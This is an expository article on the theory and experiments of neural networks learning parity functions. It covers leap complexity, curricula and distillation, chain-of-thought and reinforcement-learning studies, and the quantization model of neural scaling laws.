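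Adding $x_1x_2x_3$ to the six-bit parity cuts the predicted training time by a factor of a million, even though the target has one more term to fit. An added term helps only if it shares bits with the hard term. The target $x_1 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ still has a leap of 6, because learning that bit 1 matters doesn't help the network find the other six.

A leap of 2 needs only a logarithmic factor more examples than a leap of 1. In $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3$, once the network has learned bit 1, $w_2$ grows at a rate proportional to $w_3$ and vice versa, so both weights grow exponentially. If the constant of proportionality is 1, they take 2.3 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 1, and 4.6 to grow from 0.01 to 1. The input can therefore go from 100 bits to 10,000 while this stage takes only twice as long. The extra factor still rules out learning from a fixed multiple of $n$ examples, so the 2022 theorem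 and the conjecture agree.

The conjecture also predicts the shape of the learning curve. In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues trained 300 neurons on 100-bit strings with the target

$$x_1 + x_1\cdots x_5 + x_1\cdots x_9 + x_1\cdots x_{14},$$

whose terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits. The error fell in separate drops, one for each term, with plateaus in between. The steps needed for each term were roughly in line with the predicted $n$, $n^3$, $n^3$ and $n^4$. The training was ordinary SGD on both layers at once, with a constant step size.

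The proofs cover less than the conjecture. The upper bounds hold only for Gaussian inputs, where each input is a number drawn from a bell curve, and for particular families of targets, including single products. They also assume a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, with an extra operation that keeps the hidden weights from growing too large. For random bits, the paper proves a lower bound of about $n^L$ queries. This matches the predicted total computing time for leaps of 2 or more, since each step updates $n$ weights per neuron. But the bound applies to learners that receive only noisy correlations with the label, and SGD on single examples does not strictly fit that description.

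All these step counts assume fresh examples at every step. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a network that reuses its data could learn from about $n^{\max(L/2,\,1)}$ examples. For a parity of three bits out of 100, that would be about 1,000 examples instead of 10,000.

### Biased and correlated inputs

A pure parity has only one term, so the target itself offers no intermediate steps. Changing the input distribution can create them.

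Suppose each bit independently has an average of $\mu$, where uniformly random bits would have an average of 0. Multiplying the label by a relevant bit leaves the product of the other $k-1$, whose average is $\mu^{k-1}$. Subtracting the product of the two separate averages, $\mu^k \cdot \mu$, gives the covariance between the label and a relevant bit:

$$\mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1}.$$

The covariance is zero for an irrelevant bit. A learner can therefore find the relevant bits one at a time whenever the bias is strictly between 0 and 1.

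*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) compares learning the parity of 5 out of 128 bits when the bits are uniformly random and when each is 1 with probability 0.6. It identifies the correlation between single bits and the label as a key difference. For the biased bits, $\mu$ is 0.2 and the covariance between each of the 5 bits and the label is about 0.0015, which takes roughly 400,000 examples to detect. For uniform bits, $n^{k-1}$ is about 270 million.

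Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, used a stronger hint. Half of their examples are uniformly random. In the other half, the relevant bits are all +1 or all −1 with equal probability, and the irrelevant bits remain random. The number of relevant bits is odd, so in this half the label equals their shared value. Across the whole dataset, each relevant bit has a correlation of 0.5 with the label, and each irrelevant bit has none.

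They prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns these parities. As in the later proof by Barak and colleagues, the first gradient step identifies the relevant bits, and the output layer then learns the parity from them. On the same data, a method that reweights fixed features fails unless it has exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. However, the theorem requires $k$ to be at most about the tenth root of $n$. Ignoring constants, even 3 relevant bits would require about 59,000 input bits.

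These inputs also reveal which bits are relevant, even without labels. Any two relevant bits have the same value in 75% of the examples, while every other pair matches in 50%, so counting matches identifies the relevant set. The result shows that networks can do something that fixed features cannot, but it is weak evidence about how networks find structure that the inputs alone don't reveal. A bias that is equal for all bits avoids this problem, because the distribution of inputs is then the same whichever bits are relevant.

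### Sparse examples first

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, asked whether the order of the examples matters when the data stays the same. They tested curriculum learning, which means training on easier examples before harder ones. Their dataset mixes a small fraction $\rho$ of sparse strings, in which few bits are on, with uniformly random strings. Standard training draws from the whole mixture throughout, while curriculum training uses only the sparse strings at first and then the whole mixture.

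In most of their experiments $\mu$ was 0.98, so a sparse string of 100 bits has one bit on, on average. When exactly one bit is on, the label is −1 if that bit is relevant and +1 otherwise. This is almost the same as flipping the light-bulb switches one at a time.

The sparse strings are enough to identify the relevant bits, but not to learn their parity. With 5 relevant bits, the rule "answer −1 if any relevant bit is on" is right for 99.9% of sparse strings, because two relevant bits are rarely on together. The same rule is right for only 53% of uniformly random strings, so the second phase of training has to correct it.

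The experiments used 5 relevant bits out of 100 and a network with four hidden layers. The curriculum saved the most examples when 1% of the strings were sparse. At that setting, the network learned parities of 5, 7 and 10 bits from 100,000 examples, while standard training had more difficulty as the number of relevant bits increased. About 1,000 of those 100,000 strings are sparse, and each relevant bit is on in about ten of them, however many bits are relevant. This helps explain why longer parities were hardly any harder to learn with the curriculum.

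With fresh data, training with the curriculum took the same number of steps regardless of the fraction of sparse strings, while standard training took more steps as sparse strings became rarer. When half the strings were sparse, standard training already had a strong signal, and the curriculum slowed learning.

Abbe and colleagues also prove that, for parities of 6 or more bits, a two-layer network trained with the curriculum needs about $n$ steps, while standard training with noise added to the gradients needs at least about $n^2$ if $\rho$ is below $n^{-4.5}$. For 100-bit inputs, that means fewer than one sparse string in a billion. The curriculum saves training steps in this case, but the dataset must be large enough to contain the sparse strings, and the size required grows as $1/\rho$. The experiments are better evidence that a curriculum could be useful in practice.

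The curriculum helped less consistently when the target had several terms. It helped with $x_1\cdots x_5 + \frac{1}{2}x_1\cdots x_6$. With $x_1\cdots x_5 + \frac{1}{2}x_6\cdots x_{11}$ it helped the network learn only the five-bit term, and with $\frac{1}{2}x_1x_2 + \frac{1}{2}x_1\cdots x_6$ it made little difference. The curriculum seems to help mainly with the shortest term, which was already easy to learn in the last example.

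### A teacher's unfinished checkpoints

The labels can also supply the intermediate steps. In distillation, a small "student" network trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher" network instead of the true labels. In progressive distillation, the student learns from a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the teacher saved as the teacher trained.

In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a teacher network with 50,000 hidden neurons to train a student with 100 hidden neurons on a parity of 6 bits out of 100. The teacher's accuracy jumped after about 10 million steps. They chose checkpoints from the beginning, middle and end of the jump, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. In separate runs, they trained a student on the outputs of one checkpoint for a million steps and then on those of the fully trained teacher. Only the student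 that started with the middle checkpoint reached 100% accuracy.

During the jump, the teacher's outputs correlated much more strongly with each relevant bit than with the irrelevant ones. This correlation faded as the teacher became accurate, because the correct parity is uncorrelated with any single bit. The student received the teacher's answers as almost plain yes-or-no labels, so the useful information was in the pattern of the teacher's mistakes, which a perfect teacher would not provide.

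A teacher's mistakes can help a student learn parity, as a three-bit example shows. Suppose a half-trained teacher outputs the opposite of the majority vote of the three relevant bits. It matches the parity on six of the eight patterns, so it is 75% accurate. The Fourier expansion of the teacher's output contains each relevant bit as a separate term, which gives it a leap of 1, while the parity has a leap of 3. A student can use the teacher's answers to find the relevant bits, then learn the exact parity.

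Panigrahi and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks. A student that learns from one intermediate checkpoint and the final one needs on the order of $2^k n^2$ examples, times a factor that depends on the required accuracy. A student that learns from the true labels, or only from a sufficiently accurate final teacher, needs at least about $n^{k-1}$. For 6 bits out of 100, these come to 640,000 and 10 billion. The theorem doesn't count the training of the teacher, which had to find the relevant bits from the labels. It also assumes large batches, while the experiments used one example per step.

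They then tested the idea on language tasks with BERT, a type of model from 2018 that learns to fill in missing words. The first test used sentences generated by an artificial grammar. The teacher's loss stayed nearly flat at first, then fell quickly, then declined slowly. Partway through the fast drop, the teacher relied most heavily on the few symbols closest to the missing one, and after that it used distant symbols more. When the researchers compared checkpoints one at a time, the one from this turning point helped the student most.

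On text from Wikipedia and books, the teacher went through the same phases, and a student trained on successive checkpoints predicted missing words more accurately. Predicting from nearby words is plausibly an easier step toward using the whole context, much as learning single bits is a step toward learning a parity. But nobody knows the exact pieces of a natural-language task, whereas the Fourier expansion gives them for parity. The grammar experiment is the better evidence because it shows that the choice of checkpoint matters.

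### Does gradient descent need such a path?

These results suggest that gradient descent learns a target more easily when it can build the target from pieces that each lower the loss. Such pieces are not strictly necessary, since small networks do learn pure parities of three or four bits, even though the loss barely falls for most of training. But training takes longer as more pieces are missing, so a leap of 3 among 50 bits is feasible and a leap of 25 is not.

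A path also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the target. The symmetric target above has a leap of 1, yet very wide networks cannot learn it from a number of examples proportional to $n$. Abbe and colleagues give another case, with many relevant bits, where the target is a weighted sum of all of them plus the parity of some. The network can find every relevant bit from the sum, so the leap is again 1, but it still has to compute a long parity of bits it has already found, which may be hard in itself.

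Training can also provide a path that the target itself lacks. For a pure parity, the path can come from biased inputs, a change in the order of examples, an imperfect teacher or written-out intermediate answers. Whether gradient descent can learn a function therefore depends on the training data and the training signal as well as the function.

This rule is different from the idea that networks tend to learn simple functions. That idea concerns which function a network ends up with when several fit the data, as when weight decay leads it to the parity rather than an accidental fit to 1,000 examples. The need for a path concerns whether training can reach a function at all in a reasonable time. A simpler function can take longer to learn. The parity $x_1\cdots x_6$ is shorter to write down than $x_1x_2x_3 + x_1\cdots x_6$, but by the conjecture it takes a million times as many steps to learn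 among 100 bits.

A stricter form of the rule holds that a network finishes each piece before building on it. If that were true, it would be possible to train a deep network one layer at a time, freezing each layer once it had learned its part. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue against this with the following target, whose inputs are real numbers:

$$x_1^4 + 2x_2^4 + 0.1\left(x_1^4 + 2x_2^4 + x_3^2\right)^2 .$$

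The network's neurons square their inputs. Ideally, the lower part of the network would learn $x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$, and the next layer would use it to build the bracket and square it. But the lower part, trained alone, looks for the best fit to the whole target that it can represent. That could be

$$\left(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2\right)^2 + 2x_2^4 ,$$

which includes $x_3$ in order to imitate part of the squared bracket. This does lower the loss, but it is the wrong piece to build on. If the lower part is then frozen, every later layer inherits the error.

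When all the layers train together, the upper layers gradually learn to compute the squared bracket. Approximating it in the lower part then no longer reduces the error, so the features there move back towards $x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They prove that a variant of SGD that trains all the layers at once can learn a class of such layered targets in polynomial time, and that fixed-feature methods and certain two-layer networks cannot. They argue from examples like this one that layer-by-layer training fails, but they do not prove it. *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?* (2019) had already described the same difficulty for two hidden layers, where the second may be unable to correct the first layer's error if the first is trained alone and then fixed.

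Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar effect in AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They trained only its first layer for 80 epochs, until that layer's features stopped improving. They then trained all the layers together for another 120 epochs, and the first layer's features improved again.

Barak and colleagues' three-layer squaring networks, which learned 4-bit parities through joint training, are an even simpler case. The layered targets that Allen-Zhu and Li study still have easier parts that the network learns early. Their proof requires each deeper level to contribute much less to the target than the one before. Their result is therefore compatible with learning in pieces, as long as training can revise the early pieces later.

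## Intermediate steps: chain of thought and reinforcement learning

Writing out the calculation in the training examples also makes a parity easier to learn. When a language model writes intermediate steps before its answer, researchers call the steps a chain of thought. For parity, the natural steps are running products. If the bits are −1, +1, −1, −1, +1, the running products are −1, −1, +1, −1, −1, and the last is the parity. Each product after the first is the previous one times the next bit, so each of these steps is a parity of only two numbers.

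### One hard parity becomes many easy ones

Suppose that 25 of 50 bits are relevant and that every training example lists the product of the first two relevant bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all 25, for a total of 24 products. The learner can get each product by multiplying two numbers it can already see, but it doesn't know which two. At the last step it can see the 50 bits and 23 earlier products, which gives 2,628 possible pairs, and earlier steps have fewer. Without the intermediate products, it would have to choose among $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ possible sets of 25 bits. The intermediate products also give partial credit, since getting one right lowers the loss even if the others are wrong.

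Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, credit this approach to two earlier proofs. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) split a parity into two-bit subtasks that a model can learn in sequence. Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single update if training supplies the intermediate steps and uses teacher forcing, where the model sees the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one.

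So little training can be enough because it only has to find the right pair of tokens (the symbols the model reads and writes) for each step. In the simplified transformers of this literature, each step takes a weighted average of earlier tokens and applies a fixed function $\phi$ to it. If the average covers only the two right tokens, it is 1 or −1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, so a function with $\phi(\pm 1) = 1$ and $\phi(0) = -1$ gives their product.

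At the start, the average gives each of the $m$ tokens a weight of $1/m$. Near zero, $\phi(z)$ is about $-1 + cz^2$ for some constant $c$, and squaring the average produces the product of every pair of tokens. Only the right pair correlates with the label. If its two weights are $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$, it contributes $2c\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$ to the correlation. Raising $\sigma_a$ therefore improves the correlation at a rate of $2c/m$, while raising the weight on an irrelevant token has no effect. With 50 tokens the rate is $0.04c$, and about a thousand examples are enough to distinguish it from sampling noise.

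Whoever writes out the steps must already know which bits are relevant, so the examples contain far more information than the labels alone. This is why these proofs are consistent with the hardness of learning parity from labels.

### Why a single pass is hard for a transformer

Full parity involves no search, but a transformer that has to answer immediately must still compute a function that changes whenever any bit flips. Attention combines the inputs by taking a weighted average. With equal weights on 50 bits, flipping one bit moves the average by only 0.04, and the layers that follow must turn this into a change from +1 to −1. Their output has to switch 50 times as the average goes from −1 to 1, which requires a slope of about 50. With two bits, one flip moves the average by 1, and a slope of 2 is enough.

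A transformer can represent the steep function, but an error of 0.02 in the average puts it halfway between two opposite answers. According to Lintilhac and Shaikh's *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026), Hahn and Rofin showed in 2024 that transformers face a very steep loss landscape when learning parity.

Lintilhac and Shaikh use this steepness to derive an upper limit on the error on new strings. They construct a small transformer by hand for each target and calculate its sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves upwards around the chosen weights. For a parity of $D$ bits, their bound on the sharpness grows as $D^3$, so it is about 15,600 times larger for 50 bits than for 2. They then assume a learner that fits its training data with a solution no sharper than the handmade one and with weights no larger overall. The limit on this learner's error grows exponentially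 with the number of bits if it answers in a single pass, but only linearly if it writes out running products, because each step is then a two-bit parity.

Both results are upper limits, so they show that the guarantee gets much worse without intermediate steps, but not that the actual error does. They also don't establish that SGD finds such a solution. The experiments used 8,192 examples and targets that were weighted sums of parities of up to five bits. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the number of bits in each parity, and training converged only up to five bits.

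### A few long answers among many short ones

The earlier proofs assume that every training example includes the intermediate steps. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when only some examples do, in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They argue that internet text can naturally be viewed this way, since detailed solutions to a hard problem may exist but be rare.

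Their task is the full parity of 50 random bits. A long answer lists all 50 running products and then an end marker, while a short answer gives only the parity and the end marker. A share $p$ of the training examples has long answers. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch by next-token prediction, in which the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. This is the usual first stage of training a language model. Each training step used 256 fresh examples.

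When 75% of the training answers were long, the models soon labelled every test string correctly by writing long answers themselves. When only 25% were long, they still did no better than chance after about 10 million examples.

These results are for greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. When the same models sampled each token according to its probability, their accuracy was 62.5%. They generated long answers 25% of the time, and these were correct. The other 75% were short answers, which were correct only half the time, so the overall accuracy was $0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625$. As in the plateaus of two-layer networks, the accuracy curve stayed flat while the models made progress, but here it was flat because of the decoding rule.

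Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to new inputs, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In the main runs, an answer scored 1 if its final bit was the correct parity and 0 otherwise. Greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100% almost immediately, with a tiny fraction of the examples used in the first stage, and the greedy answers lengthened from 1 product to 50. Three reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, although one of them, STaR, became unstable when it sampled tokens very randomly and was scored only on the final bit.

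The success of reinforcement learning depended on how much next-token training came before it. When reinforcement learning started too early, the answers could become longer without becoming accurate. When only 5% of the answers were long, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 steps of next-token training and succeeded more often after 50,000.

On short inputs, next-token training could succeed without reinforcement learning. Some models eventually learned to give the parity of 11 or 12 bits in a single token, but with 12 bits only one run in three did so within 100,000 steps. As inputs grew from 6 to 12 bits, the number of examples that reinforcement learning saved seemed to grow exponentially.

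### The one-third threshold

Greedy decoding succeeded only when more than about a third of the training examples had long answers. This threshold follows from the first two decoding steps.

A long answer always begins with $x_1$. A short answer is the parity of all 50 bits, which the model cannot predict, and it equals $x_1$ half the time. The probability that the first token is $x_1$ is therefore

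$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

This is more than one half for any $p$ above zero, so a greedy model always writes $x_1$ first. It must then either stop or continue with the next product. Among answers that begin with $x_1$, the proportions that continue and stop are

$$\text{continue: } \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad \text{stop: } \frac{1-p}{1+p}.$$

Continuing is more probable only if $2p > 1 - p$, which means $p > 1/3$.

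For instance, if $p = 25\%$, then 250 of 1,000 examples have long answers and 750 have short ones. All the long answers and about 375 of the short ones begin with $x_1$, for a total of about 625. After $x_1$, the 250 long answers continue and the 375 short ones stop, so the greedy model writes $x_1$ and stops. $x_1$ matches the parity of the 50 bits on exactly half of all inputs.

Once the share of long answers passes one third, the greedy model completes the chain correctly. Its accuracy jumps from 50% to 100%, although a model just below the threshold can calculate parity about as well as one just above it.

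### How keeping correct answers makes them longer

STaR is the easiest of the three algorithms to analyse. The model writes many answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. Nearly all the long answers are right, but only half of the short ones are, so discarding the wrong answers raises the share of long ones. Starting from 25% and with 1,000 answers per round, the numbers are as follows:

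| Round | Long answers written | Long answers kept | Short answers kept | Share of long answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | 375 | 40% |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 300 | 57% |
| 3 | 571 | 571 | 214 | 73% |

The model then learns to reproduce the new shares, so each round starts where the last one ended. Each round changes the share of long answers from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, which doubles the ratio of long to short answers. One round is enough to take a share of 25% past the threshold, and six rounds are enough for a share of 1%.

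The factor of 2 is specific to parity, where long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time. On another task, each round would multiply the ratio of long to short answers by the accuracy of long answers divided by the accuracy of short ones, so answers would get longer only if long ones were more accurate.

An experiment with a third kind of answer fits this account. Tsilivis and colleagues trained models on 15-bit strings with 10% long answers, 10% medium answers that skipped about half of the products, and 80% short answers. The models learned the long format first and the medium format much later, since each medium step multiplies in two new bits at once. Reinforcement learning produced almost only long answers when it started from an early checkpoint, and both long and medium answers when it started from a late one. Adding a length penalty made the late model accurate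 and brief. With the same penalty, training from the early checkpoint failed because that model could not yet write a correct medium answer.

Tsilivis and colleagues also prove a version of the main result. Next-token training with $p$ below one third fails under greedy decoding, but STaR then succeeds after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$. The total training time is polynomial in the number of bits if long answers are not exponentially rare.

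However, the proof is for a much simpler model, which predicts each token with a separate linear rule. Its inputs for later tokens include the product of the latest output and each input bit, so every step of the chain is already available as a feature. Its rule for the first token uses only the individual input bits and cannot represent the parity, so the model fails on short answers. The transformers, by contrast, could represent the parity and failed because they had too few examples. The theorem also assumes a reward that checks the whole chain.

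### Multiplication and school mathematics

The researchers repeated the experiment on multiplication, training GPT-2 models with 124 million weights from scratch on 808,000 examples. Long answers showed the steps of the usual school method, while short answers gave only the result. When 10% or 25% of the examples had long answers, accuracy with greedy decoding stayed near zero during next-token training. Reinforcement learning then raised it rapidly, in some cases to 100%, and the models' answers became longer.

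The hardest case was multiplying seven-digit numbers when 10% of the training examples had long answers. None of the three models learned the long format in the first stage, even after up to 38 hours of training on one processor, so reinforcement learning could not then strengthen it.

The threshold here was close to one half instead of one third, probably because of the format of the examples. A short answer starts with a special marker and a long one starts with a digit, so the first token determines which kind the model will write. Greedy decoding picks whichever kind is more common among the examples.

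The tests on pretrained language models used two sets of mathematics problems. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 base model on half of the training set, keeping the worked solution in only 5% of the examples. They used the other half for reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose gradually during fine-tuning but levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned only on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly closed this gap, even after a single pass of fine-tuning, and the answers became longer. After about 100 steps, most were full solutions resembling the rare worked examples.

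Accuracy and length kept increasing after that, and the answers stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. The researchers attribute this later phase to what the model had learned in its original training. The parity model has no counterpart to it.

In a control run without any worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, only two of the checkpoints improved substantially with reinforcement learning, and their answers did not get longer. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning was amplifying the rare long examples in the other runs. It also shows that a pretrained model can sometimes improve in another way.

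The results for MATH, a set of harder competition problems, are less clear. These runs used versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning produced the largest relative gains after fine-tuning with few worked solutions, and the answers again became longer. But some of the improved answers ignored the format of the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the models were using what they had learned in earlier training. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the models had already trained heavily on MATH before their release.

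Part of the parity result transfers to these tasks. In all of them, models that mostly saw short answers wrote short, inaccurate ones, and reinforcement learning then made the answers longer and more accurate with relatively few examples. The transfer is less surprising because the researchers built the same mixture of short and long answers into every dataset. The data already contained correct long solutions in a format that was easy to tell from the short one, and a program could check the answers. The experiments show how reinforcement learning can bring out a skill that next-token training has already taught, but they don't show it discovering a method that is absent from the data. They also leave open whether the text used to train large models contains rare solutions to the problems that matter.

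The parity results weaken one common explanation for long answers. Some problems require more sequential computation than a transformer can do in a single pass, so a model needs written steps to solve them. A transformer can compute parity in a single pass, but the answers still grew longer because long answers were easier to learn. Both reasons may apply to multiplication and mathematics problems.

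### Feedback on each step

Lyu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions. They studied a one-layer transformer that learns a parity of $k$ bits in levels. The first level multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, the next multiplies those products in pairs, and so on, so a parity of 16 bits takes four levels.

They proved that the feedback each step receives is what matters. Suppose a model should write $x_1x_2 = +1$ but writes −1, then correctly multiplies this by $x_3 = +1$ and writes −1 again. A fixed answer key has +1 for the second step, so that step is marked wrong even though the multiplication was right. In parity, one early error reverses the sign of every later entry. While the model is still guessing the first step at random, a fixed key therefore gives the later steps no useful signal.

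Fine-tuning without teacher forcing has this problem, because the model continues from its own earlier steps while the loss compares its steps with a fixed answer key. In the proof, the model learns one level per update, so 16 bits take four updates. Reinforcement learning with a process reward, which checks each step against the model's own previous step, learns all the levels in a single update. Fine-tuning with teacher forcing, which always shows the model correct earlier steps, also does this in one update. Lyu and colleagues conclude that experiments comparing fine-tuning with reinforcement learning should account for the type of supervision.

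Lyu and colleagues also conclude that a reward for the final answer alone carries little information about a parity. That reward was enough in the main runs of Tsilivis and colleagues because their transformers could already write a correct chain a quarter of the time, so the reward only had to favour one format over the other. In the setting that Lyu and colleagues analyse, the model still has to find out which bits to multiply.

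The researchers help the one-layer model by setting a mask by hand that lets each level read only the level directly below it. They call the masked model "pretrained", but no training produced the mask.

### Revealing the solution from the end

Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, studied a case where the training examples contain complete solutions but there are too few of them to learn from directly. Their task gives the model 16 bits, $x_1$ to $x_{16}$. For each one, the model writes a bit $y_i$ of its own choice and then the running product

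$$z_i = z_{i-1}\,x_i\,y_i,$$

starting from $z_0 = 1$. All 16 products have to be right, so a model that guesses succeeds once in 65,536 attempts.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 1,024 solved examples, and it learned the format but not the rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning then failed too. The model almost never produced a fully correct answer, so the reward stayed at 0.1, the amount given for an answer in the right format.

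Their method, adaptive backtracking (AdaBack), shows the model the first part of a solution and rewards it for completing the rest. If only the last step is missing, a guess is right half the time, so the model gets frequent feedback. Once the model can do the last step, the program also hides the step before. In this idealised form, the method turns one search with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success into 16 searches, each with a 1 in 2 chance. The actual program varies the revealed portion at random, separately for each example, and reveals less when the model does well.

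With AdaBack, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 iterations. R3, an earlier method that mixes partly revealed solutions of all lengths from the start, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations. Unlike the curricula in the previous section, which put easier inputs first, AdaBack keeps the inputs the same and changes how much of the solution the model has to produce.

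On mathematics problems the differences were much smaller. The table shows test accuracy in percent for the Llama model with 3 billion weights. DeepScaleR is a harder problem set than MATH, and the last two columns are for variants of GSM8K that the researchers made to be unfamiliar to the model.

| Training | DeepScaleR | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K in base 7 | Two GSM8K problems joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
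| Reinforcement learning only | 6.6 | 15.0 | 63.7 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 17.7 | 72.7 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
| AdaBack only | 10.6 | 19.1 | 73.3 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then AdaBack | 12.5 | 19.9 | 70.7 | 49.9 | 42.2 |

The second row is the fairest comparison for AdaBack, since the method in the first row uses no worked solutions. The better of the two AdaBack versions scores 0.6 to 6.5 points higher than the second row, but on two of the tasks AdaBack does slightly worse than the standard method when the model is fine-tuned first. AdaBack gave no benefit where ordinary reinforcement learning soon solved nearly all the training problems, as with an instruction-tuned Llama model on MATH.

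Amani and colleagues also tested whether AdaBack helps a model find new solutions or only makes the ones it could already produce more likely. On GSM8K, the 1-billion-weight model trained with AdaBack solved more problems than the one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning when both had many attempts at each problem. They take this as evidence of new abilities. The parity experiment is stronger evidence, because the model almost never produced a correct answer before training with AdaBack. But in both cases AdaBack could use complete worked solutions.

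### Training a model to drop the written steps

Written steps make parity easier to learn, but they make the model slower to use because it has to generate every step before the answer. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer can learn from written steps and later answer without them.

They build on a method from 2024, implicit chain of thought, which removes the steps one at a time during training. Their version removes a whole level of products at once. A parity of 16 bits has 15 products in four levels. Training starts with all of them visible, then hides the lowest 8, then the lowest 12, then the lowest 14, leaving only the final answer. This takes four stages instead of the 15 needed to remove products one at a time. Each stage trains one layer of the transformer, which learns to compute a level from the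 output of the layer below. The finished model gives the parity in a single pass.

The proof requires one gradient update per stage and a number of examples polynomial in the input length. This does not contradict Lintilhac and Shaikh's poor guarantee for single-pass answers. Their handmade transformer computes the whole parity from one average, so it needs a very steep function. With four layers, each layer only multiplies pairs, so no step needs a function steeper than the one for two-bit parity.

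A deep enough network can therefore represent the solution without producing intermediate steps. The steps matter during training because they give each layer a target that gradient descent can learn.

Huang and colleagues report that experiments with multi-layer transformers agree with the theory, but the model in the proof has much of the solution built in. A fixed function turns the average of two bits into their product, so training only has to find the pairs. Special gates control what each layer passes on, and the program rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every update so that small errors don't accumulate. The attention mask follows the levels of the calculation, and the number of layers has to match the number of levels. For most tasks given to language models, nobody knows the right levels in advance.

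## Many parity tasks at once: sudden skills and smooth scaling laws

The networks so far each had one target to learn, but a language model has to learn many things from the same text. Its average loss across all of them falls smoothly as developers add weights or data. The loss roughly follows a power law, so each doubling of either removes about the same fraction of the loss that scaling can still remove. Researchers call such regularities neural scaling laws. Yet when researchers measure abilities one at a time, some seem to be missing below a certain scale and present above it.

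Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the smooth curve is an average over many sudden improvements. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different scale, no single jump is large enough to show in the average. They built a dataset out of parity tasks to test whether this could happen in a real network.

### Five hundred parities in one dataset

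In multitask sparse parity, each input has 600 bits. The first 500 are control bits, and exactly one of them is on, indicating which task applies. The other 100 are random task bits, and each task has its own set of 3 relevant bits among them. If control bit 7 is on, the label is the parity of task 7's three bits.

The tasks are not equally common. The $j$-th most common one appears with a frequency

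$$p_j \propto j^{-(a+1)},$$

and in the main experiment $a$ was 0.4. The most common task then makes up about 35% of all examples, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. In a batch of 20,000 examples, that comes to about 6,900, 275 and 11. The rarest task appears about once per batch.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU neurons for 200,000 steps on fresh examples. In separate runs, they reused a fixed dataset of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, as it does when a network learns a single parity. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most frequent task to the least, and the total loss fell smoothly along an approximate power law.

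The same thing happened across networks of different widths and datasets of different sizes. Each task had a rough scale below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. In this respect, the toy task resembles the reports about language models more than a single parity does. The results for width were noisier than those for data, possibly because the starting weights influence which tasks a small network learns.

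### From frequencies to a power law

The quantization hypothesis generalises from this dataset. It makes three assumptions:

1. Many prediction problems break down into separate skills or pieces of knowledge, the quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or not, and its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. Scaling up adds more quanta in the same order.
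3. The frequencies with which predictions use the quanta follow a power law.

The scaling law for the loss then takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that each example uses exactly one quantum, and that missing it costs the same amount of loss whichever one it is. For a parity, this cost is one bit, the loss of a coin-flip guess. After a network has learned the first $m$ quanta, its excess loss is proportional to the share of examples that use the remaining ones:

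$$\sum_{j>m} p_j \;\propto\; \int_m^\infty x^{-(a+1)}\,dx \;=\; \frac{m^{-a}}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.4$, doubling the number of quanta removes about 24% of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss takes 5.7 times as many quanta.

This gives a law for model size if every quantum takes up the same number of weights. The number of quanta a network can hold is then proportional to its size $N$, so the excess loss falls as $N^{-a}$, or $N^{-0.4}$ when $a = 0.4$.

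For data, assume that a network learns a quantum once the dataset contains at least $\tau$ examples that use it. A dataset of $D$ examples contains about $Dp_j$ examples of the $j$-th quantum, so the last one the network learns satisfies $Dp_m = \tau$. This gives

$$m \propto D^{1/(a+1)}, \qquad \text{excess loss} \propto D^{-a/(a+1)}.$$

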